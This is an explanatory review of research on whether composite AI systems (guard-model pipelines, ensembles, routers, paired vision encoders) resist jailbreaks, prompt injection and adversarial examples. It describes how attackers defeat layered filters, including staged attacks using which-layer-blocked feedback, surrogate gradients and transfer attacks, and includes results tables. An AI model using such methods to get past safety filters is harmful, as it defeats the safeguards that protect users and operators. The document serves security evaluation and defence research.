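# Does combining several AI models into one system make it harder to attack?

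## How models are combined, and why their protection does not simply multiply

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. The training works most of the time, but people keep finding wordings that get past it, so developers now surround the model with other models. The result is called a composite system, in which several models are connected so that a user interacts with them as if they were one. How much harder this system is to attack than a single model depends largely on whether its models make the same mistakes and how much an attacker can learn about each one.

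### Four ways to combine models

A guard model is a separate model that checks the input, the output or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A school's homework chatbot might use one to check each pupil's question before it reaches the main model and each answer before the pupil sees it. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual commercial arrangement as an input filter, a main model trained to decline harmful requests, and an output filter. Some operators save money with a cascade, in which a cheap model checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a stronger one.

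In an ensemble, several models judge the same input and the system combines their scores or votes. For example, an email service might run three spam detectors and discard a message when two of them flag it.

Mixed-model decoding combines two or more models at each token. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Mixed-model decoding combines the models' probabilities and chooses the next token from the result. A phone keyboard could suggest words this way by combining a general model of English with a small model of its owner's past messages.

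A router decides which of several models answers a request. For example, a shop's online assistant may send a question about opening hours to a small, cheap model and a disputed refund to a larger one. Operators mostly install routers to save money, so any security benefit is a side effect.

### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker can see

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a field, so an attacker who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each question. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, to divert it from the user's task. For example, an assistant that summarises email might open a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by who attacks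 whom, with the user working against the developer in a jailbreak and an outsider working against the user in a prompt injection.

Researchers score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempted goals the attacker achieves within the allowed number of tries. The number of tries matters a good deal. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research synthesis with advisers from 30 countries, cites developers' own figures showing that prompt injection succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries.

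Attackers also differ in what they can see, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Attackers with full access can see the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and use them to compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. Others see only scores, such as the probability a filter gives to "harmful". Those with the least access see only the final output, which may be text or just a yes or no.

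In a composite system, it also matters whether an attacker can tell which component blocked a query. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases. In the first, the attacker can query each component separately, for example because a company also sells its filter as a standalone service. In the second, every query must go through the whole chain, but the attacker can still learn where it stopped. In the third, a refusal does not reveal which component blocked the query. In 2025 the programming interface for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a query. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not, but McKenzie and colleagues found that an attacker could work it out from side effects across successive queries.

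Three families of attack recur in the experiments on composite systems.

- **Surrogate gradient.** Some components, such as a fixed threshold or a count of votes, offer no slope for an attacker to follow. The attacker puts a smooth stand-in in the component's place, follows the slope of the stand-in, and tries the result on the real system.
- **Transfer attack.** The attacker develops an attack on one model, usually one that anybody can download, and then uses it on another. It works to the extent that the two models share weaknesses, and it needs few queries to the target.
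- **Black-box optimisation.** The attacker sends queries, observes the answers and keeps whatever changes bring success closer. This takes no inside knowledge, though it can take a great many queries, which an operator may notice.

Gradient-based attacks have succeeded mostly against image classifiers, where an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable. They recommended methods that work on the text directly. They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, because people working by hand often beat the automated methods.

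A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to fit. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones, even against a single model with a simple defence. One such defence, Spotlighting, marks off the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it. When Nasr and colleagues ran standard static prompt injections against Spotlighting and a similar technique, the success rate was as low as 1%. Their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the design, so they judge a defence by the adaptive result.

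### The case for layers

Defence in depth is the engineering term for using several imperfect safeguards together. Bengio and colleagues argue that every current technique for managing AI risk has flaws, but that layering them "can offer much stronger protection against risks". Their layers are training, filters around the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to absorb harm.

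The argument is strongest when the layers examine different things. Clever wording in a request cannot directly influence an output filter that sees only the answer, which is why McKenzie and colleagues built theirs that way. Layers can also help without being fully independent. If a system blocks whatever any of its filters flags, another filter can only add to what the system catches. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that designers could in principle do better than independence by choosing each layer for its strength against whatever is most likely to get through the others.

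For some threats, redundancy multiplies an attacker's work. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns web names into addresses. The servers are in different places, so a saboteur would need close to 13 times as much effort to wreck all 13 sites as to wreck one. But a single software flaw present in every server would let an intruder into all of them with little extra effort.

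Defence in depth is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where harm gets through only if the holes in the slices line up. James Reason proposed the image to explain accidents such as medical mishaps. In his model, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarises it, the holes open and close at random, and the model is about chance "as opposed to deliberate action". An attacker, however, deliberately looks for places where the holes line up and can remember where the last one was.

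### The arithmetic of three layers

Suppose a system has three layers, and each lets through 1 random attempt in 1,000. How many tries does an attacker need, on average?

Suppose three layers each let through one attempt in 1,000. If passing one layer makes an attempt no likelier to pass the next, and the attacker sees only the final result, these chances multiply. One attempt in a billion gets through, so the attacker needs about a billion tries, which would take almost 32 years at one query per second. This estimate also assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones and that the attacker learns nothing from failures.

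If the attacker can see which layer blocked an input, they can work on each layer separately. After about 1,000 tries, they find something that passes the first layer. They keep it and vary the rest of the input until it also passes the second layer, then do the same for the third. The number of tries adds instead of multiplying, so the total is about 3,000, or 50 minutes at the same pace. This works only if the attacker can change one part of the input without undoing what another part achieved. Otherwise they would have to start over each time and would still need the billion tries, even with feedback. It also assumes that the operator does not cut the attacker off before they finish. McKenzie and colleagues used this kind of staged attack to break a working pipeline of guard models.

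In the last case, the attacker needs no feedback. If whatever passes one layer passes all of them, the second and third layers add no protection, and about 1,000 tries are enough. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) make the same point about AI safety techniques in general: if all of them had exactly the same failure modes, using them together would give no additional protection.

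In some ordinary products, the number of guesses needed to break a PIN has dropped from the product of its parts to their sum. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) describes home routers that let a device join the network with an eight-digit PIN. Eight digits allow 100,000,000 combinations, but the router's reply revealed whether the first four digits were right, and the last digit was a checksum that anyone could calculate from the others. An attacker therefore needed at most 10,000 tries for the first half and 1,000 for the second, or 11,000 in all. Many routers also set no limit on wrong guesses. One manufacturer, Technicolor, locked its routers for five minutes after five failures. The lock did not increase the number of tries needed, but Technicolor's own test found that going through every PIN would then take about 189 hours.

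Real layers usually fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. Littlewood and Strigini give the formula for two of them, A and B. Let θ<sub>A</sub>(x) be the probability that layer A misses a particular attack x, and Q<sub>A</sub> the average of that over all the attacks that arrive, and likewise for B. Then

P(both miss) = Q<sub>A</sub> × Q<sub>B</sub> + cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

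The last term, the covariance, is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks, zero when their misses are independent, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. Littlewood and Strigini note that in some experiments with ordinary software, the covariance was much larger than the product term. They judge the claim that two layers that each fail 1 time in 1,000 will together fail only 1 time in 1,000,000 to be "rarely (if ever) correct".

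An invented example shows how much the covariance can matter. Suppose 1% of attacks are of a kind that each layer misses one time in ten, and every layer stops all the rest. Each layer then misses 1 attack in 1,000 overall, as before. Three such layers together miss 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than the 1 in a billion we get by multiplying their overall miss rates. This assumes the mix of attacks stays the same. An attacker who works out which kind the layers sometimes miss will send only that kind, and 1 in 1,000 of those attacks will get past all three layers. The attacker is then back to needing about 1,000 tries, even without seeing the individual layers' verdicts.

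### Do separate designs fail separately?

The classic test of the independence assumption is a 1986 experiment in software engineering. Engineers of safety-critical software had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

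Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove faults the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same 1,000,000 random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

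Individually, the programs were very reliable. Twenty-three of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that there would have been about 127 inputs with two or more failures if the failures had been independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

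Copying does not seem to explain the shared faults, because those that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also thought that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones.

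Knight and Leveson limited their claim to a single, fairly small program, and they wrote that N-version programming might still work, only less well than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that the critics were misdescribing their work.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the same specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs written with different tools, and in different languages,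 often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues tested every possible trio of the 48 programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst trio, though, failed on 419 inputs, and many of the faulty programs had made the same geometric mistake. A failure rate of 419 in a million is fair for a radar operator facing random inputs, but an attacker who knew the 419 inputs would send only those.

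Language models that answer questions directly show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that went wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is larger between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Nobody was attacking the models in these studies, so the results measure shared gaps in knowledge more than shared vulnerability to attack, but they are still a bad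 sign for a defence that combines several models of the same family.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

Layers multiply their protection only under special conditions, but their false alarms accumulate easily. If three filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, a harmless request gets past all three with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. The system's false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks, is then about 3%. If the three filters always erred on the same requests, the rate would stay at 1%, so the independence that a designer wants against attackers also increases false refusals.

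An operator who will tolerate only 1% false refusals overall has to relax each filter until it blocks about 0.33% of harmless requests, which lets more attacks through. Alternatively, the system can block a request only when at least two of the three filters flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, this reduces false refusals to about 0.03% without relaxing any filter. But if each filter misses 1 attack in 1,000, the system then misses about 1 in 330,000, compared with one in a billion when any single filter can block a request.

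A finding that three filters stop more attacks than one means little unless both arrangements refuse the same share of harmless requests, because one filter with a stricter threshold might have done as well. McKenzie and colleagues therefore adjusted every pipeline they tested to refuse 15% of a set of harmless queries before comparing how many attacks got through. This rate, which they consider impractically high for most applications, favoured the defender.

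## Combined defences for image classifiers, from 2017 to 2026

The first systematic tests of combined defences used image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed set. An attacker can fool a classifier with an adversarial example, a picture with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier give the wrong label, such as "car" for a photograph of a dog. Images suit this research because an attacker who has the classifier's weights can use its gradient to alter a picture in tiny steps, and because researchers can measure exactly how far the altered picture is from the original.

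He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They studied two combinations whose designers had chosen parts to complement each other, and a third they assembled themselves from unrelated detectors. An adaptive attacker with full access to the classifier and every defence beat all three.

### Distortion as a measure of difficulty

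If an attack works on every picture, its success rate is 100% whatever the defence, so the rate can't show whether one defence is better than another. He and colleagues therefore compared distortion, the amount by which the attacker had to change the picture. They wrote each picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and measured the distance between the original x and the altered picture x′:

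distortion = √( Σ (x′<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>)² )

They drew 100 random pictures from each of two standard collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and left out any that the classifier already got wrong. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each made up of 784 grey pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as ships and frogs, each stored as 3,072 numbers. A distortion of 0.2 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture would change each number by less than one of the 255 brightness steps used in image files.

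A higher figure means the defence made the attack harder. But each figure is only the smallest change the attack found, and a better attack might find a smaller one.

### Three combinations that failed

The first defence, feature squeezing, came from Xu, Evans and Qi. It makes two rougher copies of each picture. One copy has fewer shades, which removes tiny changes to many pixels. The other is smoothed by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The defence then runs the classifier on the original and both copies, and flags the picture if the three sets of label probabilities differ too much. Xu, Evans and Qi found that, against a static attacker, it told altered pictures from normal ones with 99.74% accuracy.

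He and colleagues attacked each part separately and then the whole detector. They succeeded on every picture against the whole detector, with these average distortions:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer shades alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination needed 23% more distortion than its strongest part. The distortion of 4.76, which He and colleagues still call very small, would shift every pixel by 17% of the range from black to white if it were spread evenly. On CIFAR-10, the combination needed less distortion than its strongest part did alone. It should have needed at least as much, since a picture that gets past the combined detector has to fool the classifier in much the same way with and without the reduction in shades. The figure of 0.945 probably overstates how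 strong the single part was, because the attack on it was likely not the best one available.

Abbasi and Gagné designed a specialist ensemble with one classifier trained on all ten digits and 20 specialists each trained on only some of them. For each digit, one specialist covers the digits that attacks most often confuse it with, and another covers the rest. If the votes split, the system can reject the picture as suspicious. They assumed that nobody could fool all the relevant members simultaneously. Warren He and colleagues picked a random wrong digit for each MNIST picture and made every member that could vote for that digit do so, which gave the wrong answer the highest possible confidence. The attack needed an average distortion of 2.50, 81.2% more than was needed to fool a single classifier.

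Part of that increase may have come from a harder task. The 81.2% appears to be measured against the 1.38 in the table, and in the squeezing experiments any wrong label counted as a success, while here the attacker had to produce one particular digit. The ensemble was also weakest when the target was a digit often confused with the true one under attack, which was the case its designers had tried to strengthen. The average distortion then fell to 1.86.

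He and colleagues built their own combination from three published detectors for CIFAR-10, rejecting a picture if any of the three flagged it. One detector examines the picture itself, one the classifier's inner layers, and one its final hidden layer, where it checks whether the values fall in a region typical of normal pictures. The attack needed a distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the same classifier with no defence, and both distortions are invisible. He and colleagues report that the strongest detector alone required nearly as much distortion as all three, so combining them accounts for little of the increase.

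They then took attacks made against one detector and tried them on the other two:

| Attack made against | Fools picture detector | Fools inner-layer detector | Fools final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

He and colleagues use this table to argue that the combination was hardly stronger than its parts because pictures that fool one detector often fool the others too. The results for the final-layer detector fit this explanation, since it missed more than 90% of the attacks made against either of the others. The rest of the table fits less well. Where the success rate was 18% or 21%, the other detector caught about four attacks in five, so the detectors did have different weaknesses. An attacker who could only copy attacks from one detector to the next would have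 failed often, but He and colleagues' attacker had full access and could attack all three detectors together.

### Folding several models into one loss function

A gradient attack needs a loss function, a single number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. The attacker follows the gradient in small steps that lower this number. Against the specialist ensemble, He and colleagues used

loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖² + c × Σ<sub>j</sub> J(F<sub>j</sub>(x′), y\*)

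The first term is the squared distortion, which keeps the changes small. In the second, J measures how far classifier F<sub>j</sub> is from giving the wrong label y\* that the attacker wants, and the sum runs over every classifier that can vote for that label. The constant c sets the weight of success relative to small changes. Each step depends on all these classifiers because they contribute to one total.

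Detectors don't vote for a label, so He and colleagues treated "this picture is adversarial" as an eleventh label next to CIFAR-10's ten. They defined a new classifier that gives the eleventh label whenever any of the three detectors would flag the picture, and otherwise gives the original classifier's label. If the new classifier gives a picture an incorrect CIFAR-10 label, the picture has fooled the original classifier and evaded all three detectors. The attacker can therefore use a method designed for a single model against the whole system.

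This is why multiplying miss rates is a poor guide to how well a combination resists an attacker with full access. The calculation assumes that attempts get past each layer by luck, but a gradient attack tries to adjust one attempt to get past them all. A combination still helps if the changes that fool one member make another harder to fool, because the attacker then needs a larger change to fool both. In He and colleagues' experiments, this conflict between members was mild.

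### Getting past a step with no slope

Some components give the attacker no gradient to follow. Feature squeezing rounds each shade to the nearest of a few allowed values, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged and the gradient is zero. Counting votes has the same effect, because slightly raising a member's score for the wrong label usually doesn't change its vote.

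He and colleagues got around the rounding by attacking a version of the classifier without it and checking along the way whether the altered picture also fooled the real version. This worked on at least 99% of the pictures at every level of rounding they tried, but they warned that it might not work in general. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) turned this use of a stand-in into a general method, the surrogate gradient.

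Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. In the forward pass, the picture goes through the layers and produces an answer. In the backward pass, the computer works back from the answer to find how much each input number contributed. Athalye and colleagues keep the real component in the forward pass, so the attacker always sees the system's true response. Only in the backward pass do they replace it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences clean up a picture before classifying it and return something close to what they received. For a clean-up step g followed by a classifier f, the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing, which has a slope of 1. This gives

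∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The slope is slightly wrong, so the attack takes more steps, but the errors tend to have little effect over many steps. Keeping the real component in the forward pass is important. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another became many times less effective.

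Some defences shift or blur each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random change may point the wrong way for the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many random changes.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven had seemed robust because they hid or scrambled the gradient. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the other two defences was adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks on a model during training and teach it to classify the altered pictures correctly. A model trained this way still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack.

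That 47% is a robust accuracy, the share of pictures a classifier still gets right when an attacker can change them within a fixed limit. Later papers mostly report robust accuracy instead of distortion. For CIFAR-10, the attacker can usually change each number in the picture by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

### Ensembles whose members learn to differ

If attacks carry over between models with similar weaknesses, one response is to train the members of an ensemble to be different. Verma and Swami did this in 2019 using error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message even when some of its bits arrive wrong. Each class gets its own string of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one position in the string. One member might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, while another separates a different random group. The system chooses the class whose string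 is closest to the members' combined answers, so it should still choose correctly when a few members are wrong.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested this system and 12 other defences from leading conferences. They were suspicious of the original evaluation because it reported that the ensemble classified nearly 40% of pictures correctly even when the attacker could change every number by up to 0.5. Changes that large can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which a classifier can only guess at, so the original attack must have been flawed.

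The cause was a series of operations between the members' outputs and the final answer, which made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations while computing the attack, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. Aiming the attack at each wrong label in turn, from several starting points, brought it below 5%. They concluded that combining several networks into one defence is "extremely error-prone", but that a simple attack often works once someone finds it.

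Pang and colleagues had tried a more direct way to get diversity. They added a term to the training objective that rewards differences in how members spread probability over the wrong labels. If the members favour different wrong labels, an attacker should have trouble making them all choose the same one. The original evaluation used many attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that several were nearly identical, so surviving all of them was little more evidence of robustness than surviving one. They report circumventing this ensemble too.

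Nearly all of the 13 defences had come with some kind of adaptive test, but the designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that some of the underlying ideas might add robustness, but that only a strong adaptive evaluation could show it.

*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) combines many classifiers. Its system for CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, has 22 classifiers that each see the picture after a different transformation, such as a rotation, a shift or the removal of noise. The system combines their outputs by voting or averaging. Against attackers who knew nothing of the ensemble, it usually made fewer errors than an adversarially trained classifier did.

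Meng and colleagues also tested attackers with full access. One attack targeted the classifiers one at a time, adding changes to the picture until enough classifiers were wrong. With a tight limit on distortion, only 7.4% of the altered pictures fooled the majority vote. With the loosest limit, 71.8% did, and on average 18 of the 22 classifiers were wrong. Each of these pictures took 34 seconds to make, 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended classifier, and the changes were large enough that a person might notice them. In a similar test on MNIST, a separate detector caught 89.8% of the altered pictures, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

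ATHENA made attacks slower and more visible, but how much slower is uncertain. The attack computed its changes with a fast method that follows the gradient for a single step, and He and colleagues had warned in 2017 that this method can fail where slower ones succeed. Even if the factor of 170 is right, 34 seconds is a short time for an attacker who needs only one picture.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and its re-evaluation

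Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble inside a single network. They noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's middle layers often still represent a dog, so they attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined their predictions by vote. The network also receives each picture at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small shifts, which they compare to the constant tiny movements of the human eye.

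A new rule called CrossMax combines the votes. With an ordinary average, an attacker can make one member so confident in the wrong label that it outweighs the others. CrossMax first rescales the scores so that no single member or label can dominate. It then gives each label its median score, or a score near the top such as the third-highest, instead of the average. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so that one extreme bid doesn't set the price.

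On AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, they measured robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, which beat the best previous results. They also had reason to think the gradient was sound, because when they let an attack change a picture without limit, the result looked to a person like the target class, as tends to happen with truly robust models.

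Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the randomness and the CrossMax rule did make the gradient misleading. To test the original evaluation's attack, they first rebuilt the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the pictures, so it was too weak to show much about the defence.

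Their own attack replaced CrossMax, the voting rule, with a plain average. They built adversarial images against that version, then tested them on the real system. The table gives the robust accuracy after each improvement to the attack. They trained the models themselves with the published code, because the larger models behind the best original results were not public, and attacked 100 images from each dataset.

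| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard suite | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding the plain average as a surrogate for CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding averages over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more steps and other refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

An earlier version of the re-evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured each one's changes from the previous attack's output instead of from the original picture, so the changes could add up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the changes had reached up to 20 times the permitted size. Fort wrote that the defence "maintains non-trivial robustness" when the limit is properly enforced. Zhang and colleagues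 fixed the mistake, and from then on saved each altered picture to disk and checked it with a separate program. The table's figures come from the corrected version, in which the defence keeps some robustness, but far less than AutoAttack had suggested.

### Combinations that did help

Combining models has produced gains when developers trained the whole combination against attacks. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) compared several arrangements on CIFAR-10, attacking each with 500 gradient steps. A single ordinary classifier had a robust accuracy of 4%, and two averaged together had 2%. A single adversarially trained classifier reached 44%. Two classifiers adversarially trained separately reached 47% together, the same as one adversarially trained classifier about twice the usual size. Two classifiers trained together, with attacks on their averaged output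 throughout training, reached 52%.

That is five points better than the alternatives of similar size. Most of the protection came from adversarial training itself, which also reduced accuracy on untouched pictures from 95% for the ordinary pair to 87% for the pair trained together.

In a larger ensemble of four models trained together, the members had robust accuracies of 23.7% to 43.9% when Grefenstette and colleagues attacked each alone, while the whole ensemble had 49.7%. This resembles Littlewood and Strigini's favourable case, in which each layer tends to catch what the others miss. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member may be most confident on the pictures where it is robust, and so carry more weight there, but they didn't test this.

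Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, also found some benefit from error-correcting codes. They changed the architecture of ensembles that use these codes and found them more robust than ordinary ensembles under adaptive attack. An adversarial training method designed for these ensembles made them more robust still. Philippon and Gagné also note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

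Defences that rely on randomness have a weaker record. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) describes a network that adds random noise inside its layers and combines the results of 50 runs. Combining the runs improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points over a single run under weak attacks, but reduced it under strong ones. Once an attack fools most of the noisy runs, a vote among them is reliably wrong, while a single run may still be right by chance. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found a similar limit in systems that choose at random among several separate models. A standard gradient attack could be extremely effective against these systems when their models were normally trained. Because the models had the same architecture, the attack found pictures that fooled all of them, even without averaging over the random choice.

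Randomised smoothing is an exception, because it comes with a proof. The system makes many copies of a picture, often 1,000 or so, adds different random noise to each, and takes a vote among one model's answers. Changing the original picture slightly makes only a slight difference to the mix of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label would get a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Then no attack with a distortion below

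R = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

can change the winner, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and the winner gets 99% of the votes, R is about 0.58. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in He and colleagues' squeezing experiments failed at an average distortion of 0.214.

The guarantee holds for any attack within the limit, including future ones. It is probabilistic only because the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies. It doesn't cover larger changes or ensure that the winning label is correct. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. When Meng and colleagues tried randomised smoothing on CIFAR-100, its error rate stayed between 57% and 65% across all their attacks. It did worse than a classifier with no defence on unaltered pictures and against the mildest attacks. The proof doesn't depend on diversity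 among models, since all the votes come from one model.

### Several vision encoders in one language model

Some language models accept pictures as well as text. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers that the language model can process, and some developers use two encoders because each picks up different details. Malik, Naseer and Khan tested whether a robust encoder can protect a fragile one in such a pair in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

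The researchers used LLaVA, an openly available model, and scored its descriptions of 500 photographs by how closely they matched captions written by people. Higher scores are better and can exceed 100. The attacker had full access and could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. CLIP, the usual encoder, was not trained to resist attacks. FARE is a version of CLIP with some adversarial training added later, and AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H were adversarially trained on a very large scale.

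| Encoders | Score on untouched pictures | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.49 | 12.35 |
| FARE | 117.94 | 61.07 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.43 | 93.84 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.40 | 93.21 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.94 | 18.07 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.79 | 64.76 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.89 | 94.44 |

Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G improved the captions for unaltered pictures, so a developer might want the pair. Under attack, though, it reduced the caption score from 93.21 to 18.07, close to that of CLIP alone. Malik and colleagues conclude that such a pair is no more robust than its least robust encoder. In their tables, the weaker encoder's score is a close approximation of the pair's rather than a strict limit. Pairs sometimes scored slightly above their weaker member, and on one set of questions about pictures, AdvXL-G and CLIP together did slightly worse than CLIP alone. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025)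 recommends using a single, highly robust encoder, but it isn't independent confirmation because it had already published the same caption scores for these pairs.

The pair failed even though its members had different weaknesses. Malik and colleagues made adversarial pictures against a model with CLIP and showed them to a model with AdvXL-G. The second model's captions scored 110.32, almost the same as for unaltered pictures. This is nearly ideal diversity by the standard of He and colleagues' transfer table.

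The difference arises because a vision encoder, unlike a filter, can't block anything. It passes its description of the picture to the language model, which was trained to rely on both encoders and has no way to detect that one of them is now wrong. The attacker therefore needs to corrupt only the weaker encoder.

### What carries over to text

Distortion has no direct counterpart in text. In the image experiments, the altered picture has to look like the original, and a defence can succeed by forcing the attacker to make visible changes. Someone trying to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot can word the request in any way, as long as the answer is useful. Evaluations of text defences therefore need other metrics, such as the number of queries or hours of work an attack takes, or the share of harmful requests that get an answer.

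The gradient methods carry over only partly to text. An attacker can add a text filter's score to a loss function as easily as an image detector's, but has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient at one token is a poor guide to the effect of swapping in another. This gives text systems some protection that image classifiers lack. Many companies also keep their filters' weights secret, whereas nearly all the attackers described here had full access.

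Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between static and adaptive tests in 2025 when they re-tested detectors that read text. The idea behind the joint loss function also works without gradients, because an attacker who can see how close an attempt came to passing each filter can search for wording that passes them all.

An attacker can use pictures as well as text against a language model that accepts both. Malik and colleagues also used gradients to alter pictures so that toxic answers became more likely, then paired these pictures with harmful written requests. Models with robust vision encoders produced substantially less toxic text under this attack, although nobody had trained them to resist jailbreaks.

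## Text filters under a fixed test and under an attacker who tries again

Text defences have had much the same history as image defences. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 text defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the designers' own tests, attacks on most of the 12 had almost never succeeded.

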